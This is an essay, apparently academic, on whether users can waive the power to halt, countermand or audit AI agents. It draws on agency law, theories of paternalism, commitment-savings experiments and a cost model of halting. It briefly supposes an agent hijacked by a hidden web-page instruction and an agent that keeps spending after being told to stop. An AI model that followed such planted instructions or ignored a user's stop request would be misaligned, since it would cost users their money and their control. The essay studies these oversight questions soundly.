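The American rule is section 3.10 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of judge-made law that courts often follow but no legislature enacted. Under the text in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the principal ends the agent's authority by telling him so, "notwithstanding any agreement between principal and agent", and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. English courts apply the same rule. The UK Supreme Court's *Bailey and another v Angove’s PTY Limited* (2016) traces it to 1797, when a judge called powers of attorney (documents that authorize one person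 to act for another) "revocable from their nature".

Section 3.10 covers halting an agent. Section 8.09 covers countermanding one, by obliging the agent to follow the principal's lawful instructions. Section 8.09 doesn't include section 3.10's words about overriding an agreement, but a principal who can end all of an agent's authority can presumably end part of it, for example by withdrawing permission to buy from one shop.

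### The power to revoke and the right to revoke

A principal has the power to revoke an agent's authority if she can end it by saying so. She has the right to revoke it if she can do so without owing the agent anything. A principal who promises to keep an agent for a year gives up the right for that year but keeps the power.

Suppose a furniture maker appoints an agent to sell her tables for a year at a 10% commission and promises not to end his authority early. After four months she tells him to stop. He may no longer sell her tables, and he can't make her keep him on. But if he would have sold another $60,000 worth by the end of the year, he has lost $6,000 in commission. She owes him about $3,000, which is the lost commission minus the $1,000 in travel costs he avoids and the $2,000 he earns by selling for someone else instead.

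In *Stoll v. Stoll* (1936), a father had persuaded his son to leave a job and manage the father's business and property at the same salary until the father's estate was distributed. About two years later, a court found the father incompetent, which ended the son's authority. The son couldn't insist on managing the property, but the California Supreme Court let him sue for his losses. The father hadn't revoked the authority himself, so the court reasoned by analogy from earlier cases about revocation. Under those cases, a principal who has promised not to revoke "still retains the power to terminate the agency" but must pay damages if he uses it.

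Under the same rule, the family could drop its shopping agent and owe almost nothing, since a provider loses little when someone stops buying groceries through it mid-month. The rule would be less welcome to the investor who wants a year-long lock. If her agent were a human broker, she could dismiss him in month three because he had made a serious mistake, but she could also dismiss him in a panic. In that case she would owe him damages, but his lost fees might be too small to deter her.

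### Why the promise doesn't bind

The UK Supreme Court's explanation starts from trust. An agent can commit the principal as if she had agreed in person, so he owes her loyalty, and courts don't force people to stay in such relationships. This reason is weaker for software, because a user who has to keep a shopping agent running isn't tied to a person she has come to distrust, although she may well distrust the company behind it.

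Deborah DeMott, the law professor who was the Restatement's sole Reporter, or lead drafter, gives an explanation that applies better to AI agents. An agent represents what the principal wants now, not what she wanted when she signed. Under the Restatement, an agent's authority depends on what he reasonably believes the principal wishes "at the time of taking action". Once she has told him to stop, he can't reasonably believe that she wants him to go on, whatever the contract says. The rule therefore doesn't help someone like the young Russian nobleman in Derek Parfit's thought experiment, who asks his wife to hold him to his ideals if he later loses them.

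DeMott's reason also applies to an AI agent that places orders in a user's name. Once the user has told it to stop, its next order no longer reflects what the user wants, whether a program or a person places it.

### Powers that protect a lender

The main exception is for what the Restatement calls a power given as security. In an English case from 1830, a landowner gave his creditor a power of attorney to sell his land and pay the debt out of the proceeds. If the landowner could have revoked that power, the creditor could have lost his protection just when he needed it. So the law lets a borrower make such a power irrevocable.

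The exception fits the reasons for the rule, because the creditor sells the land for his own benefit and doesn't claim to represent what the landowner currently wants. The American Law Institute therefore treats such a power as distinct from an agent's ordinary authority. Under section 3.13, the power ends when the borrower has paid the debt, when using it becomes illegal or impossible, or when the person it protects gives it up. The Restatement makes a similar exception for some shareholders' proxies, where legislation allows them to be irrevocable.

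English law sets two conditions. The parties must agree that the authority is irrevocable, and they must intend it to secure a debt owed to the agent or the agent's interest in property. The furniture maker's agent does not meet the second condition because he only hopes to earn commission. Commission he has already earned is a debt, so authority that secures its payment could qualify.

Angove's, the winemaker in the 2016 case, sold wine to British retailers through an agent that became insolvent. Two retailers still owed about A$875,000. Angove's told the agent to stop collecting, but the agent's liquidators wanted to collect the money and deduct the agent's commission before passing on the rest. The UK Supreme Court held that the agent's authority to collect ended as soon as Angove's revoked it, because the contract didn't describe the authority as irrevocable and deducting commission was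 only a convenient way for the agent to get paid. If the liquidators had won, Angove's might have had to claim the remaining 95% as an ordinary creditor of an insolvent company.

The lender to the small firm has a much better case than those liquidators. It advanced money against the invoices and asked for the promise as part of the loan. If the contract gives the lender an irrevocable power to collect payments until the firm has repaid the loan, the firm can't end that power by changing its mind. In a leading case from 1848, however, a grain dealer who had lent money to his principal lost because he made the loans after receiving his authority and independently of it. A lender doesn't gain an irrevocable power by learning, after making the loan, that an AI agent collects the firm's invoices.

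Even a well-drafted clause gives the lender less than it asked for. The exception secures repayment, which doesn't always require a particular program to keep running. If the firm halts the agent and the lender can collect its share directly from the customers, the lender still has its security. The power also covers only money that customers owe, so the firm could countermand duplicate invoices without interfering with that power. The lender also doesn't need to stop the firm from auditing the agent.

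A provider couldn't use this exception just by writing "irrevocable" into its terms, because a subscription fee is much like a commission. A provider that pays for a user's groceries and bills her later is in a stronger position, since she owes it a debt. Its power to collect that debt from her card might be irrevocable, but this wouldn't entitle it to keep buying her food.

### When the principal can no longer decide

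An agent's authority normally ends when the principal loses the mental capacity to make the decision herself. Under section 3.08 of the Restatement, a written durable power of attorney can keep that authority in effect after she loses capacity, or make it begin then.

This exception is narrower than it looks, because under the D.C. Code's *Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority*, a durable power survives the principal's incapacity but ends if she revokes it. It protects her plans if she develops dementia, for example, but not if she changes her mind. It would suit the elderly man whose AI agent pays his carer every Friday, because the payments could continue after he became unable to manage them. Someone else, such as a guardian, would then need the power to halt the agent if it went wrong. A durable power wouldn't help the investor, because people who panic in a market crash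 are still legally capable of deciding to sell.

### Outsiders who haven't heard

A seller may deal with an agent without knowing that the principal dismissed the agent the day before. Under section 2356 of the California Civil Code, a bona fide transaction with the agent still binds the principal if the other party had no actual knowledge of the revocation.

Suppose a café owner dismisses her buyer on Monday. On Tuesday he orders $900 of coffee from her usual supplier, who hasn't heard about the dismissal. She has to pay the supplier, but she can claim the money from the buyer, who knew he had no authority.

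The Restatement reaches a similar result through apparent authority, which an agent has when the principal has led outsiders to believe that he may act for her. Revoking his actual authority doesn't by itself end his apparent authority, which lasts until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that he still has permission. That may happen before the outsider knows for certain that his authority was revoked. A supplier who had heard a credible rumor of the buyer's dismissal might therefore lose under the Restatement but win in California.

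If courts applied these rules to AI agents, a user would have to warn the businesses her agent deals with as well as halt the agent. The café owner can telephone her six suppliers, but a shopping agent may deal with hundreds of websites. Canceling the agent's payment card removes much of the need for warnings, because the next shop sees a declined payment, but it doesn't help with orders on credit. For those, the user would have to pay the shop and then try to recover the money from whoever ignored her instruction, and the provider's terms may cap the amount.

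Protecting outsiders in this way disadvantages users, but it makes an unwaivable power to halt less disruptive because a shop can accept an agent's order without first checking whether the user has just stopped the agent.

### The duty to keep accounts

The closest precedent for audit is the agent's duty to account. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Duties of Agents and Principals* lists a duty to keep proper records of the principal's money and property, and a separate duty to inform her of all material facts that affect her interests. Maine law requires anyone acting under a power of attorney to record all receipts, payments and transactions made for the principal.

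Financial records alone would not give a user all the information she needs. In the earlier example of the $450 purchase, the accounts would show the price and the seller but not the cheaper offer. The duty to inform should cover the cheaper offer, because a lower price for the same item is plainly material to a buyer.

A principal can sign away much of this protection, and agency law provides no non-waivable right to audit. Section 8.12 of the Restatement makes the duty to keep and present accounts subject to any agreement with the principal, and in Maine the power of attorney can change the duty to keep records.

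Agency law may protect the right to audit an agent less than the right to revoke the agent's authority because a principal who can revoke can usually get the accounts anyway. Even if she has waived her right to an accounting, she can threaten to dismiss an agent who won't show her the books. That threat usually works on a human agent with a few clients. A user can make the same threat to an AI provider with millions of customers, but the company has little reason to negotiate with her.

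Agency law is stricter about consent to disloyalty. If the agent in the $450 example were human and took a secret payment from the seller, he would breach his duty of loyalty unless the principal had validly consented. Under section 8.06, he must act in good faith, disclose the material facts and deal fairly with her when he asks for consent. Her consent must also cover either a specific transaction or a specified type of transaction that she could expect in the ordinary course, so a clause approving whatever arrangements the agent might make would probably fail. However, the principal may say that she doesn't wish to know the facts, and whoever drafts a standard form could try to include that statement on her behalf.

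### Is an AI agent an agent in law?

All these rules assume the agent is a person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes a definition of agency as an authority or capacity "in one person" to create legal relations between a principal and outsiders.

DeMott herself thinks that AI agents fall outside this law. In *A Warning on Agentic AI*, a review of DeMott's new article on the subject, Mik (2026) reports that she regards an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", not as the legal agent of either. A legal agent must answer for the losses it causes, and software has no assets to pay with. DeMott also warns that treating software as a legal agent would bring in unwelcome rules. For example, the law treats a principal as knowing material facts that her agent knows, so a user might count as knowing about a defect mentioned in a document that only her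 software had processed.

If an AI agent is only a tool, it has no authority for anyone to revoke. A user who runs the program on her own computer can still switch it off. But if the provider controls the switch, section 3.10 doesn't help the user, and she has to rely on her contract or some other law.

The tool theory could also leave the user responsible for more of what happens after she tries to stop the agent. Mik argues that if an AI agent is a tool, its user can be held liable without the doctrine of apparent authority. Mik also doubts that customers see a company's bot as separate from the company, and a Canadian tribunal treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of the airline's website. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes a similar American ruling, under which an AI agent can't violate hacking law but the person using it might.

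A better way to apply agency law is to treat the provider as the agent. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, rejects the idea that software can be a legal agent, partly because developers' instructions override the user's and so divide its loyalty. But the paper concludes that the company supplying the service could be one if it takes full responsibility for what its software does. In one of the paper's examples, an imaginary literary agency uses AI to pitch a new author's book to hundreds of publishers, and the agency is the author's legal agent. By contrast, a traveler who books a flight through an airline's own AI agent is the airline's customer, so she has no legal agent to dismiss.

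If the provider were treated as the agent, a user could end the company's authority by sending it a message, even if the stop button was broken and the software kept running. Anything the software then bought would be outside that authority. Section 8.09 forbids agents to act beyond their authority, so the user would have a claim against the company for any loss, unless the terms validly limited it. Users' contracts mostly lack this protection.

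Providers would resist this. The Loyal Agents survey found that some business contracts expressly deny that the provider is the customer's agent. Under section 1.02 of the Restatement, such a denial isn't decisive. Agency depends on whether the company agreed to act on the user's behalf and under her control. But a company can argue that it agreed only to supply software, and its argument is stronger if its terms make the user responsible for everything the software does. *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that providers often use their terms to narrow users' remedies. I doubt a user would win such a case easily.

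Other scholars want to keep agency law and adapt it. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses it to identify what can go wrong. According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), he found that it is hard to tell what an AI agent knows and ought to disclose, how far its authority extends, and whether it is serving the user's interests. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, thinks existing agency law is inadequate for dealing with the "shadow principals" behind AI agents, but she would rework its tools.

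Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that modern software engineering addresses several of agency law's concerns, arguably by constraining software more strongly than the law constrains a human agent. Revocation may be a good example. A dismissed human buyer can keep placing orders until suppliers learn of the dismissal, but software can't use an account that rejects its credentials. This only helps a user who can cancel those credentials, so if someone else controls them, she still needs a legal right to have them cancelled.

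### A right to delegate that includes the power to stop

In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of delegation to a different dispute, over whether websites may block their customers' AI agents. They argue that someone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent, which needs no entitlement of its own because it exercises hers. If that is right, it's hard to see what entitlement would let a provider keep the agent working in her account after she has told it to stop.

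Zhang and Xu make revocability part of their definition of a "delegation right," which lets an account holder authorize an automated proxy to use her account for her. The proxy acts as her representative and does not become a new account holder. It can do only what she could already do and has authorized. The right covers only how she uses the account, so it doesn't give access to new services or data. They argue that if she couldn't revoke the permission, delegation would start to resemble handing over the account.

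They also say revocation should cancel the agent's active credentials and stop its pending actions while leaving the user's account open. Users should be able to see logs of what the agent did, when, and under what authorization. The provider would be responsible if it ignored a revocation or failed to keep the required logs, which differs greatly from the terms providers now write.

Under their scheme, a website couldn't turn away an agent merely because it was automated if the agent had a certificate showing that it met standards such as these. The website could still block agents without one. Zhang and Xu designed the scheme for conflicts such as the one between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, and they don't discuss users who waive the power to stop an agent. But the scheme would discourage such waivers, because a provider that sold an agent its users couldn't halt would risk losing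 the certificate, and with it the agent's protected access to websites.

The proposal has two weaknesses on the question of waiver. Zhang and Xu's economic model compares ways of dividing control between users and websites, but it takes revocability as given, so it can't show whether users would be better off if they could sell their power to revoke. Their definition also has no exception for authority given as security for a debt. Under it, the small firm could cut off the agent that repays its lender at any time, although English courts have let borrowers give up that kind of power since at least 1797.

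## Is a ban on waiver paternalistic?

A ban on waiver would overrule some users who understand what they are agreeing to. Suppose a provider charges $12 a month for a shopping agent and takes off $3 for anyone who promises not to halt it before the end of the month. A user whose card has a monthly limit of $50 reads the clause, works out that she can't lose more than $50 before she is free to stop, and accepts. If courts won't enforce her promise, the provider has little reason to give her the discount. Nobody tricked or pressured her, and only her own money is at risk. The law lets her put her life savings into one company's shares, so she may fairly ask why it won't enforce a promise that would save her $36 a year.

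The investor who wants a trading agent she can't halt for a year has a stronger complaint than someone who would give up the power to halt an agent for a discount. She wants a more binding arrangement, which she couldn't get at any price under a ban.

A ban on waiver can be paternalistic toward users even if it restricts only the provider. In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg describes a borrower who urgently needs capital and can get it only at 50% interest, which a usury law forbids. The law punishes the lender, but it also denies the borrower a loan he wants, for his own good, which Feinberg calls indirect paternalism.

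Many laws have several purposes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether a rule is paternalistic if legislators passed it for paternalistic reasons but other reasons would have been enough. A ban that also protects customers from an agent that bills them twice might not count as paternalistic. But the user with the $50 limit endangers no outsiders, so the justification for the ban has to be her own interests or those of other users.

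### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

John Stuart Mill opposed nearly all interference with choices that affect only the chooser, but he made an exception for a person who sells himself into slavery. In the passage that Feinberg quotes, Mill says that we leave people's choices alone out of regard for their liberty, and that a person's choice is evidence that he finds the result desirable, or at least bearable. Someone who sells himself gives up all later use of that liberty, which was the reason for respecting his choice. Once he can't leave, his staying is no longer evidence that slavery suits him. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom can't require that he be "free not to be free".

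The point about evidence also applies to AI agents. A family that keeps a shopping agent it could halt at any moment is probably satisfied with it. If the family can't halt the agent, we can't infer satisfaction from the fact that the agent is still running.

The rest of Mill's argument applies poorly here, because delegating a task gives up very little freedom. The family loses control of one card's spending until the end of the month, but it can still shop elsewhere, complain, and leave when the month is over. Feinberg also warns that if the aim is to preserve as much freedom as possible, Mill's reasoning would justify bans on cigarettes and fried food, since an early death ends a person's freedom too. The same reasoning would count against any agreement that significantly narrows someone's options, which could include a two-year phone contract.

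Mill's reasoning would have more force against an agent with irrevocable control of someone's bank accounts, correspondence and home for ten years. That is a reason to limit how much control a person can give up, and for how long, but hardly a reason to regulate giving an agent irrevocable control of grocery shopping for a month.

Feinberg doesn't accept Mill's reasoning even for slavery. He imagines a sane, generous man who sells himself into slavery for ten million dollars to pay for medical research. Feinberg would still refuse to enforce the contract, but because the state would have to hunt down runaways and bring them back in irons, and because it couldn't reliably tell willing slaves from deranged or desperate ones. Enforcing a promise not to halt an agent would be far less brutal. At worst, a court would order the user to pay damages or would decline to make the provider stop the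 agent.

### Did the user really choose?

Hard paternalism, in Feinberg's terms, protects competent adults even from their fully voluntary choices. Soft paternalism permits the state to intervene only when a choice is substantially involuntary, or temporarily to find out whether it is. Ignorance or coercion can make a choice involuntary. The soft paternalist asks only whether the choice was the person's own, not whether it was wise. Feinberg doubts that soft paternalism should be called paternalism.

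A soft paternalist could void the clause in the family's shopping terms, because the family didn't know it was there. She would have to respect the choices of the user with the $50 limit and the investor, who both understood their terms. So her case for a ban depends largely on how many users resemble the family.

The best-known evidence comes from software. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software retailers. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. The threshold for opening it was low, since the 2009 working paper by Bakos and colleagues counted anyone who had the license open for at least one second.

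These figures weaken a common argument for leaving standard terms alone. According to that argument, a seller usually can't tell which buyers read the terms, so if enough of them do, it has to offer everyone terms that those readers will accept. In one theoretical example, a third of buyers had to be informed for this to work. The 2009 paper estimated that a software company would do better to lose every buyer who reads the terms than to add a single term that buyers would like, maintenance and support. If buyers of AI agents behave similarly, a provider that added a clause barring users from halting the agent would lose almost no sales.

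Making terms easier to find doesn't seem to help much. *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012) found that displaying a license more prominently had little effect on how many people read it, and that those who did read it were equally likely to buy regardless of its terms. A short warning that "you cannot stop this agent until the 31st" might work better than a link to a long license, but these results are a reason to test one before relying on it.

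Users who skip the terms may still consent to some of them, because they may be sensibly deciding to trust a well-known company. Bakos and colleagues found that shoppers opened licenses more often when the company was small or the product was freeware, which suggests that they read when they have more reason to worry. A user who trusts the company arguably accepts its ordinary terms, but it is much harder to believe that she accepts a surprising one, such as a promise not to stop a program that is spending her money. The study also can't show that unread terms are bad, because a company may treat customers well to protect its reputation.

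Nor do the figures bear on the investor. Evidence about clauses that nobody opens can't show that she misunderstood the one she asked for.

Some firms understand the waivers they sign and others don't. Arguments for freedom of contract often assume that commercial parties are sophisticated and rational, but Sepe acknowledges in *Freedom of Contract* that critics frequently object to this assumption. A soft paternalist would ask what the firm knew about the waiver clause.

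*Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2020) found, in four studies of contracts formed through fraud, that clauses consumers had ignored when signing still had a significant, damaging effect on them later. If AI agents' terms work the same way, a user who finds a clause forbidding them to halt the agent may leave it running even though no court would enforce the clause.

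A legislature could decide that checking each user's understanding is hopeless and void every such clause. Feinberg considers this approach for slavery contracts, where wrongly permitting one enslavement is so terrible that it may be right to turn away many people who truly consent. Wrongly enforcing a waiver would do far less harm with a shopping agent, but so would wrongly voiding one, since the user with the $50 limit loses only her $3 discount. She would lose it to protect people who don't read the terms, not because the legislature thinks she can't look after herself. That seems fair for ordinary consumer terms, but it isn't fair to the investor, who would lose the whole point of the product.

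### Refusing to help

A court can decline to enforce a waiver without punishing the user who signed it. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that such refusals need not be paternalistic. In a passage quoted in *Exploitation, Social Justice*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, she writes that we may refuse to be complicit in another person's immoral project "without displaying an improper attitude". A judge who won't help a provider hold a family to a hidden clause may be concerned with the provider's conduct and with what courts should support, and not with whether the family can run its own affairs.

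Shiffrin adds that this doesn't fully justify the refusal, because the judge still needs a reason to find the contract objectionable. The judge has a good reason if the provider hid the clause so that it could charge for release from it. A reason is hard to find in the investor's case, because the provider is giving her what she asked for at a price she knows.

Shiffrin's point about declining to help also covers AI agents less well than most contracts. A landlord usually needs a court to enforce an unfair lease, so the court can protect the tenant by refusing. But a provider that controls the switch can keep the agent running without a court. To protect the user, the state has to order the provider to stop or require it to build a control that she can use herself, and both of these are commands rather than refusals to help.

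Anthony Kronman's *Paternalism and the Law of Contracts* (1983) gives different grounds for different limits on contracts. He thinks efficiency and fair distribution, rather than paternalism, best explain why some consumer warranties can't be waived. Other limits protect people from being trapped in a life they have come to reject. For example, an employee who quits may owe damages, but a court won't force him to keep working. Finally, cooling-off periods protect people whose judgment was clouded when they signed.

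Kronman's second ground has little to do with an agent that buys groceries, because the user doesn't have to do anything and can take up a new way of life while the orders keep arriving. It has more force if the agent publishes political messages in the name of someone who has changed her politics. His concern with clouded judgment is awkward to apply to the investor, because her judgment is likely to be clouded when she wants to get out, not when she signs.

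### Ulysses, the Russian nobleman and the investor

Circe warns Ulysses that the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear it anyway, so he plugs his crew's ears, has himself tied to the mast, and orders the crew to ignore him if he begs for release. When he begs, they leave him tied up. A law against waiving the power to halt would have required them to untie him.

Jon Elster, whose *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) made the story a standard example in philosophy, counts an act as self-binding only if it sets something in motion outside the person's own mind. An alcoholic binds himself by taking a drug that will make him ill if he drinks, but not by merely resolving to stay sober.

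By this standard, the investor's lock may restrain her less than she thinks. If she can't halt her agent, its purchases continue, but she could still open her brokerage account and sell everything, as she did in the last crash. To prevent that, the brokerage would also have to restrict the account. So her plan depends at least as much on a limit on selling as on giving up the power to halt the agent.

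It also doesn't require her to give up the power to audit. She may prefer not to look at her losses during a crash, but she can avoid looking without a contract, and she will need the record if something goes wrong.

Schelling (1980), an economist who studied self-control, gives an example that favors the later self, whereas the Ulysses story favors the earlier one. A boy goes to bed with one blanket too few. In the night he is too cold to fetch another, and he curses his earlier self for the decision. At the next bedtime he is warm again and makes the same mistake. The investor may be like the warm boy when she signs in a calm month, with no real sense of how it feels to watch her savings shrink.

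So we can't just ask which wish came first. Feinberg suggests asking which was more voluntary. If a man asks a friend to wake him at five and then mumbles that he has changed his mind, the friend should follow the earlier request. If he made the earlier request in a rage or a deep depression, the friend should follow the calmer, later one.

This test can't decide between two wishes that are equally clear-headed, as in Parfit's case of the Russian nobleman. The nobleman is a socialist who will inherit large estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give it away automatically. He can revoke the document only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise never to give it, even if he begs her. Years later he has become a conservative and begs her to consent.

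Some philosophers say that such a thorough change makes him, in effect, a different man, and that his younger self had no right to bind him. Feinberg disagrees, because if the older man were someone else, it would be hard to explain why anyone has to keep promises or answer for past crimes. Feinberg concludes that the wife should keep her word, but allows that she might break it out of pity if keeping it would make her husband permanently miserable.

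Contract law usually gives the later self more freedom. Dagan and Heller argue in *Specific Performance* that respect for a future self's autonomy explains why courts ordinarily award damages instead of forcing people to perform. Under this rule, the Russian could keep his land if he paid damages for breaking his promise, much as a principal can dismiss a human agent early and owe him damages. But this option is of little use to someone who wants to leave herself no way out.

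Feinberg also says, more helpfully for AI agents, that the Russian can't use his loss of faith as a reason to cancel the document, because he made the document to guard against exactly that. Suppose the investor asks to halt her agent in month three. If she is panicking about a crash, this is the very request she wanted the provider to refuse. If she has noticed that a hidden instruction on a web page has hijacked the agent, her earlier wish doesn't conflict with her present one, since she never meant to protect a hijacker. The two wishes also don't conflict if she has lost her job and needs the money for rent, unless she had foreseen that and chosen the lock anyway.

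Ulysses' crew knew that they were near the Sirens, but a provider that sees a customer press "stop" while prices are falling may find it hard to tell whether she is panicking, the agent is malfunctioning, or both. If she has to prove a fault before the agent stops, she may lose her savings while the provider reviews her evidence. A provider that earns more while the agent runs also has a reason to treat every request as panic.

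### What happened when people locked up their savings

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested self-binding with real money. They worked with a Philippine bank to design an account from which customers couldn't withdraw until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. They offered it to 710 people, chosen at random from the 1,777 current and former clients they had surveyed, and 202 (28.4%) opened one. These customers wanted to restrict themselves, and a ban on every such arrangement would have denied them something they valued.

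*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) reports that the accounts raised savings by 81% on average. But half of the customers who opened one never made another deposit, and of the 62 who chose a target amount, only six reached it within a year.

John ran an experiment in low-income areas near two branches of another Philippine bank. All 913 participants made a savings plan and received a free ordinary account containing 100 pesos, about $2.40. A randomly chosen half could also open an account that committed them to regular deposits. If they defaulted, they paid a penalty to charity, which they had set themselves. A quarter could open an account like the one in the earlier trial, and the rest got no further offer.

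Of the people offered each account, 27% accepted the deposit account and 42% accepted the one that restricted withdrawals. By the date of their savings goals, an average of 130 days later, people offered the deposit account had saved 429 pesos more than those who received no further offer. For the withdrawal account, the difference was 148 pesos. These averages include people who declined the offer, so the deposit account helped some people a lot.

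Yet 55% of those who opened the account defaulted and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaulters stopped immediately after opening the account, so most of them paid the penalty without having saved much. Bad luck doesn't explain this pattern well, because most customers either stopped at once or completed the plan. John thinks many chose penalties too small to overcome their lack of self-control. People who were more aware of that weakness were less likely to open the account, but those who did chose larger penalties and defaulted less often.

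A soft paternalist who took these results as a reason to protect people from their own commitments would differ little from a hard paternalist. She might argue that if ignorance makes a choice involuntary, ignorance of one's own weakness does too. But nearly everyone misjudges themselves to some degree, so this reasoning would let her override almost any choice.

The results also don't directly support a ban, because the commitments in John's deposit accounts seem to have failed by being too weak. This counts against the compromise of letting the investor halt the agent for a fee. If the fee is too small to deter her when she panics, she will halt the agent anyway and pay the fee as well. A complete lock avoids that problem because she can't default on it.

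But a locked agent is riskier than a locked savings account. A bank customer may be unable to reach her savings when she needs them, but the money stays where it is, whereas an agent keeps trading with it. The trials show that many people want to bind themselves and that many do it badly, but they don't show how people would fare with a lock on something that keeps acting.

### A delay instead of a lock

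A cooling-off delay lets the user change her mind but makes her wait before the change takes effect. It fits soft paternalism well, since Feinberg allows a temporary intervention to find out whether a choice is voluntary. If the investor asks on Monday to end her plan and still wants to on Thursday, her request is less likely to come from momentary panic.

The delay could come before the lock begins or before she is released from it. A delay before the lock begins gives her time to reconsider whether she wants it, and has little downside because the agent isn't yet trading under the lock. It would help if she had signed on impulse, but would do nothing about a crash in month three. Dealing with a crash requires a delay between her request to be released and the release.

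A simple version would keep the agent running for three days after she asks it to stop. An agent that follows her instruction buys $100 of stock at most once a day, so it could spend no more than $300 in that time. But a hijacked agent might ignore the instruction and spend everything it can reach, so the delay would be dangerous in the case where she most needs the power to halt it.

It would be safer to let her halt the agent immediately and delay only the steps that are hard to reverse. New purchases would stop at once, but she would have to wait three days to sell the shares or cancel the plan for good. If she didn't confirm her decision by then, the agent would resume. A panicking investor would miss a few $100 purchases, possibly at good prices, while an investor with a faulty agent could stop further trades as soon as she noticed the fault. She should also be able to inspect the record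 and cancel a single mistaken order without waiting.

A crash can last for months, and under this arrangement someone who is still frightened on the fourth day can confirm her decision and sell. A longer wait would do more to prevent this, but it would also keep her from her own money if she lost her job. The restriction on selling could also be costly if a hijacked agent had filled her account with worthless shares, so she would need a faster way to sell when there is evidence of a fault. The arrangement also depends on the agent being safe to pause. If it has borrowed money to trade, or has promised to deliver shares it hasn't yet bought, stopping it halfway could leave her worse off than letting it finish.

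## What does it cost to make the right non-waivable?

If a user can't give up the power to halt her agent, she can't sell it either, and everyone who deals with her has to allow for the chance that she will use it. We can use a simple model to work out when the losses from this restriction outweigh its benefits. Let q be the probability that she will want to halt the agent during the contract, b her benefit from halting it, and k the resulting loss to everyone else. Her expected benefit from keeping the power is q × b, and the expected loss to the others is q × k.

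Suppose a shopping agent has a 5% chance of going wrong, in which case halting it would save the user $400 and leave the provider with $100 of wasted work. The power to halt is then worth $20 to the user (5% of $400) and costs the provider $5 (5% of $100). The provider won't pay her more than $5 to give it up, so she should keep it, and she will if she judges the odds correctly.

But suppose she thinks the chance is only 0.5%. She then values the power at $2 and gives it up for a $3 discount. Because it is actually worth $20 to her, she is $17 worse off. The provider gives the $3 discount to avoid a $5 cost, so it is $2 better off. Together they lose $15, which a ban on waiver would have prevented.

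This happens only if her estimate is badly wrong. The provider will pay at most $5, so she sells only if she puts the chance below 1.25%, a quarter of the true figure. But if the waiver is in terms she never opens, she makes no estimate and may get no discount. Without a discount, she loses the full $20 and the provider gains $5, so the joint loss is again $15.

With b and k swapped, halting an agent midway through organizing a wedding reception would save the user $100 but leave the provider with $400 in canceled bookings. If there is a 5% chance that this situation arises, the power to halt is worth $5 to the user and costs the provider $20. Both would gain if she sold that power to the provider for $10. If the law forbids the sale and lets her halt for free, she will halt whenever it saves her $100. Each halt wastes $300, an average of $15 per user. She may well bear that loss herself,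 if the provider raises its price by $20 to cover a power worth $5 to her.

With these figures, a ban gains $15 for each shopper who would have waived by mistake and loses $15 for each wedding customer who would have waived for good reason. It does nothing for shoppers who would have kept the power anyway. The case for a ban is therefore strongest where stopping an agent costs little. If the family halts its grocery agent mid-month, the provider loses almost nothing, whereas a halt could cost the small firm's lender thousands. A ban would cost little in the grocery case even if few families would have waived by mistake.

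The model assumes that a user who halts her agent is better off for it. The investor who wants a year-long lock expects halting to leave her worse off, so a ban on waiving the right has the further drawback of stopping her from binding herself.

### Charging for a halt

A law could also let every user halt her agent but make her pay k, the actual cost to others. The shopper would pay $100 to save $400, so she would halt. The wedding customer would have to pay $400 to save $100, so she would let the agent finish. The table shows the average gain or loss per user, counting the effects on everyone, compared with never halting.

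| Rule | Shopping agent (b = $400, k = $100) | Wedding agent (b = $100, k = $400) |
|---|---|---|
| User has waived the power to halt | $0 | $0 |
| Free, non-waivable halt | +$15 | −$15 |
| Halt at price k | +$15 | $0 |

Charging for each halt gives the best result for both agents. It works even if the user misjudged the odds when she signed, because she decides whether to halt once something has gone wrong, when she has a better idea of what halting would save. The provider has little reason to ask for a waiver, because the charge covers the cost of the halt. Agency law already does something similar when a principal dismisses a human agent early.

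k is hard to determine. Suppose a caterer has spent $200 on food for a $600 order and would have spent another $250 to complete it. If the user's agent cancels, the caterer loses the $200 and a $150 profit. Porat and Sugarman discuss charging people who revoke a deal only for the other side's wasted spending, which would be $200 here. Under that rule, a user who would save $250 by canceling will cancel, although it costs the caterer $350. Charging the full loss prevents this, but someone has to prove the lost profit.

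Providers know their own costs and have a reason to exaggerate them, and hardly anyone will go to court over $100. A legislature could set a standard fee instead, and it would do better to err low. If the true cost is $100 and the fee is $50, the only wasteful halts are those that save the user between $50 and $100, and each wastes less than $50. If the fee is $450, it deters the shopper who would have saved $400, which wastes $300 after subtracting the true cost.

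Fees also deter poor users more. Someone with $60 in the bank can't pay $100 up front, even to save $400. Billing her later helps, but she often won't know whether anything is wrong. If she sees a 30% chance of a fault that would cost her $400, halting is worth $120 to her on average, more than the $100 fee. A user with savings would probably halt, but one who would miss the rent if she paid for a false alarm might wait.

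Charging for a safety stop can also be perverse. If the provider's mistake caused the malfunction, the user would be paying the company at fault. If the halt protects outsiders, k is the wrong price. Suppose halting a faulty invoice agent saves the small firm $50, saves its customers $300 and costs the provider $100. The firm won't pay $100 to save $50, so the agent keeps running, even though halting it would leave the firm, its customers and the provider $250 better off in total.

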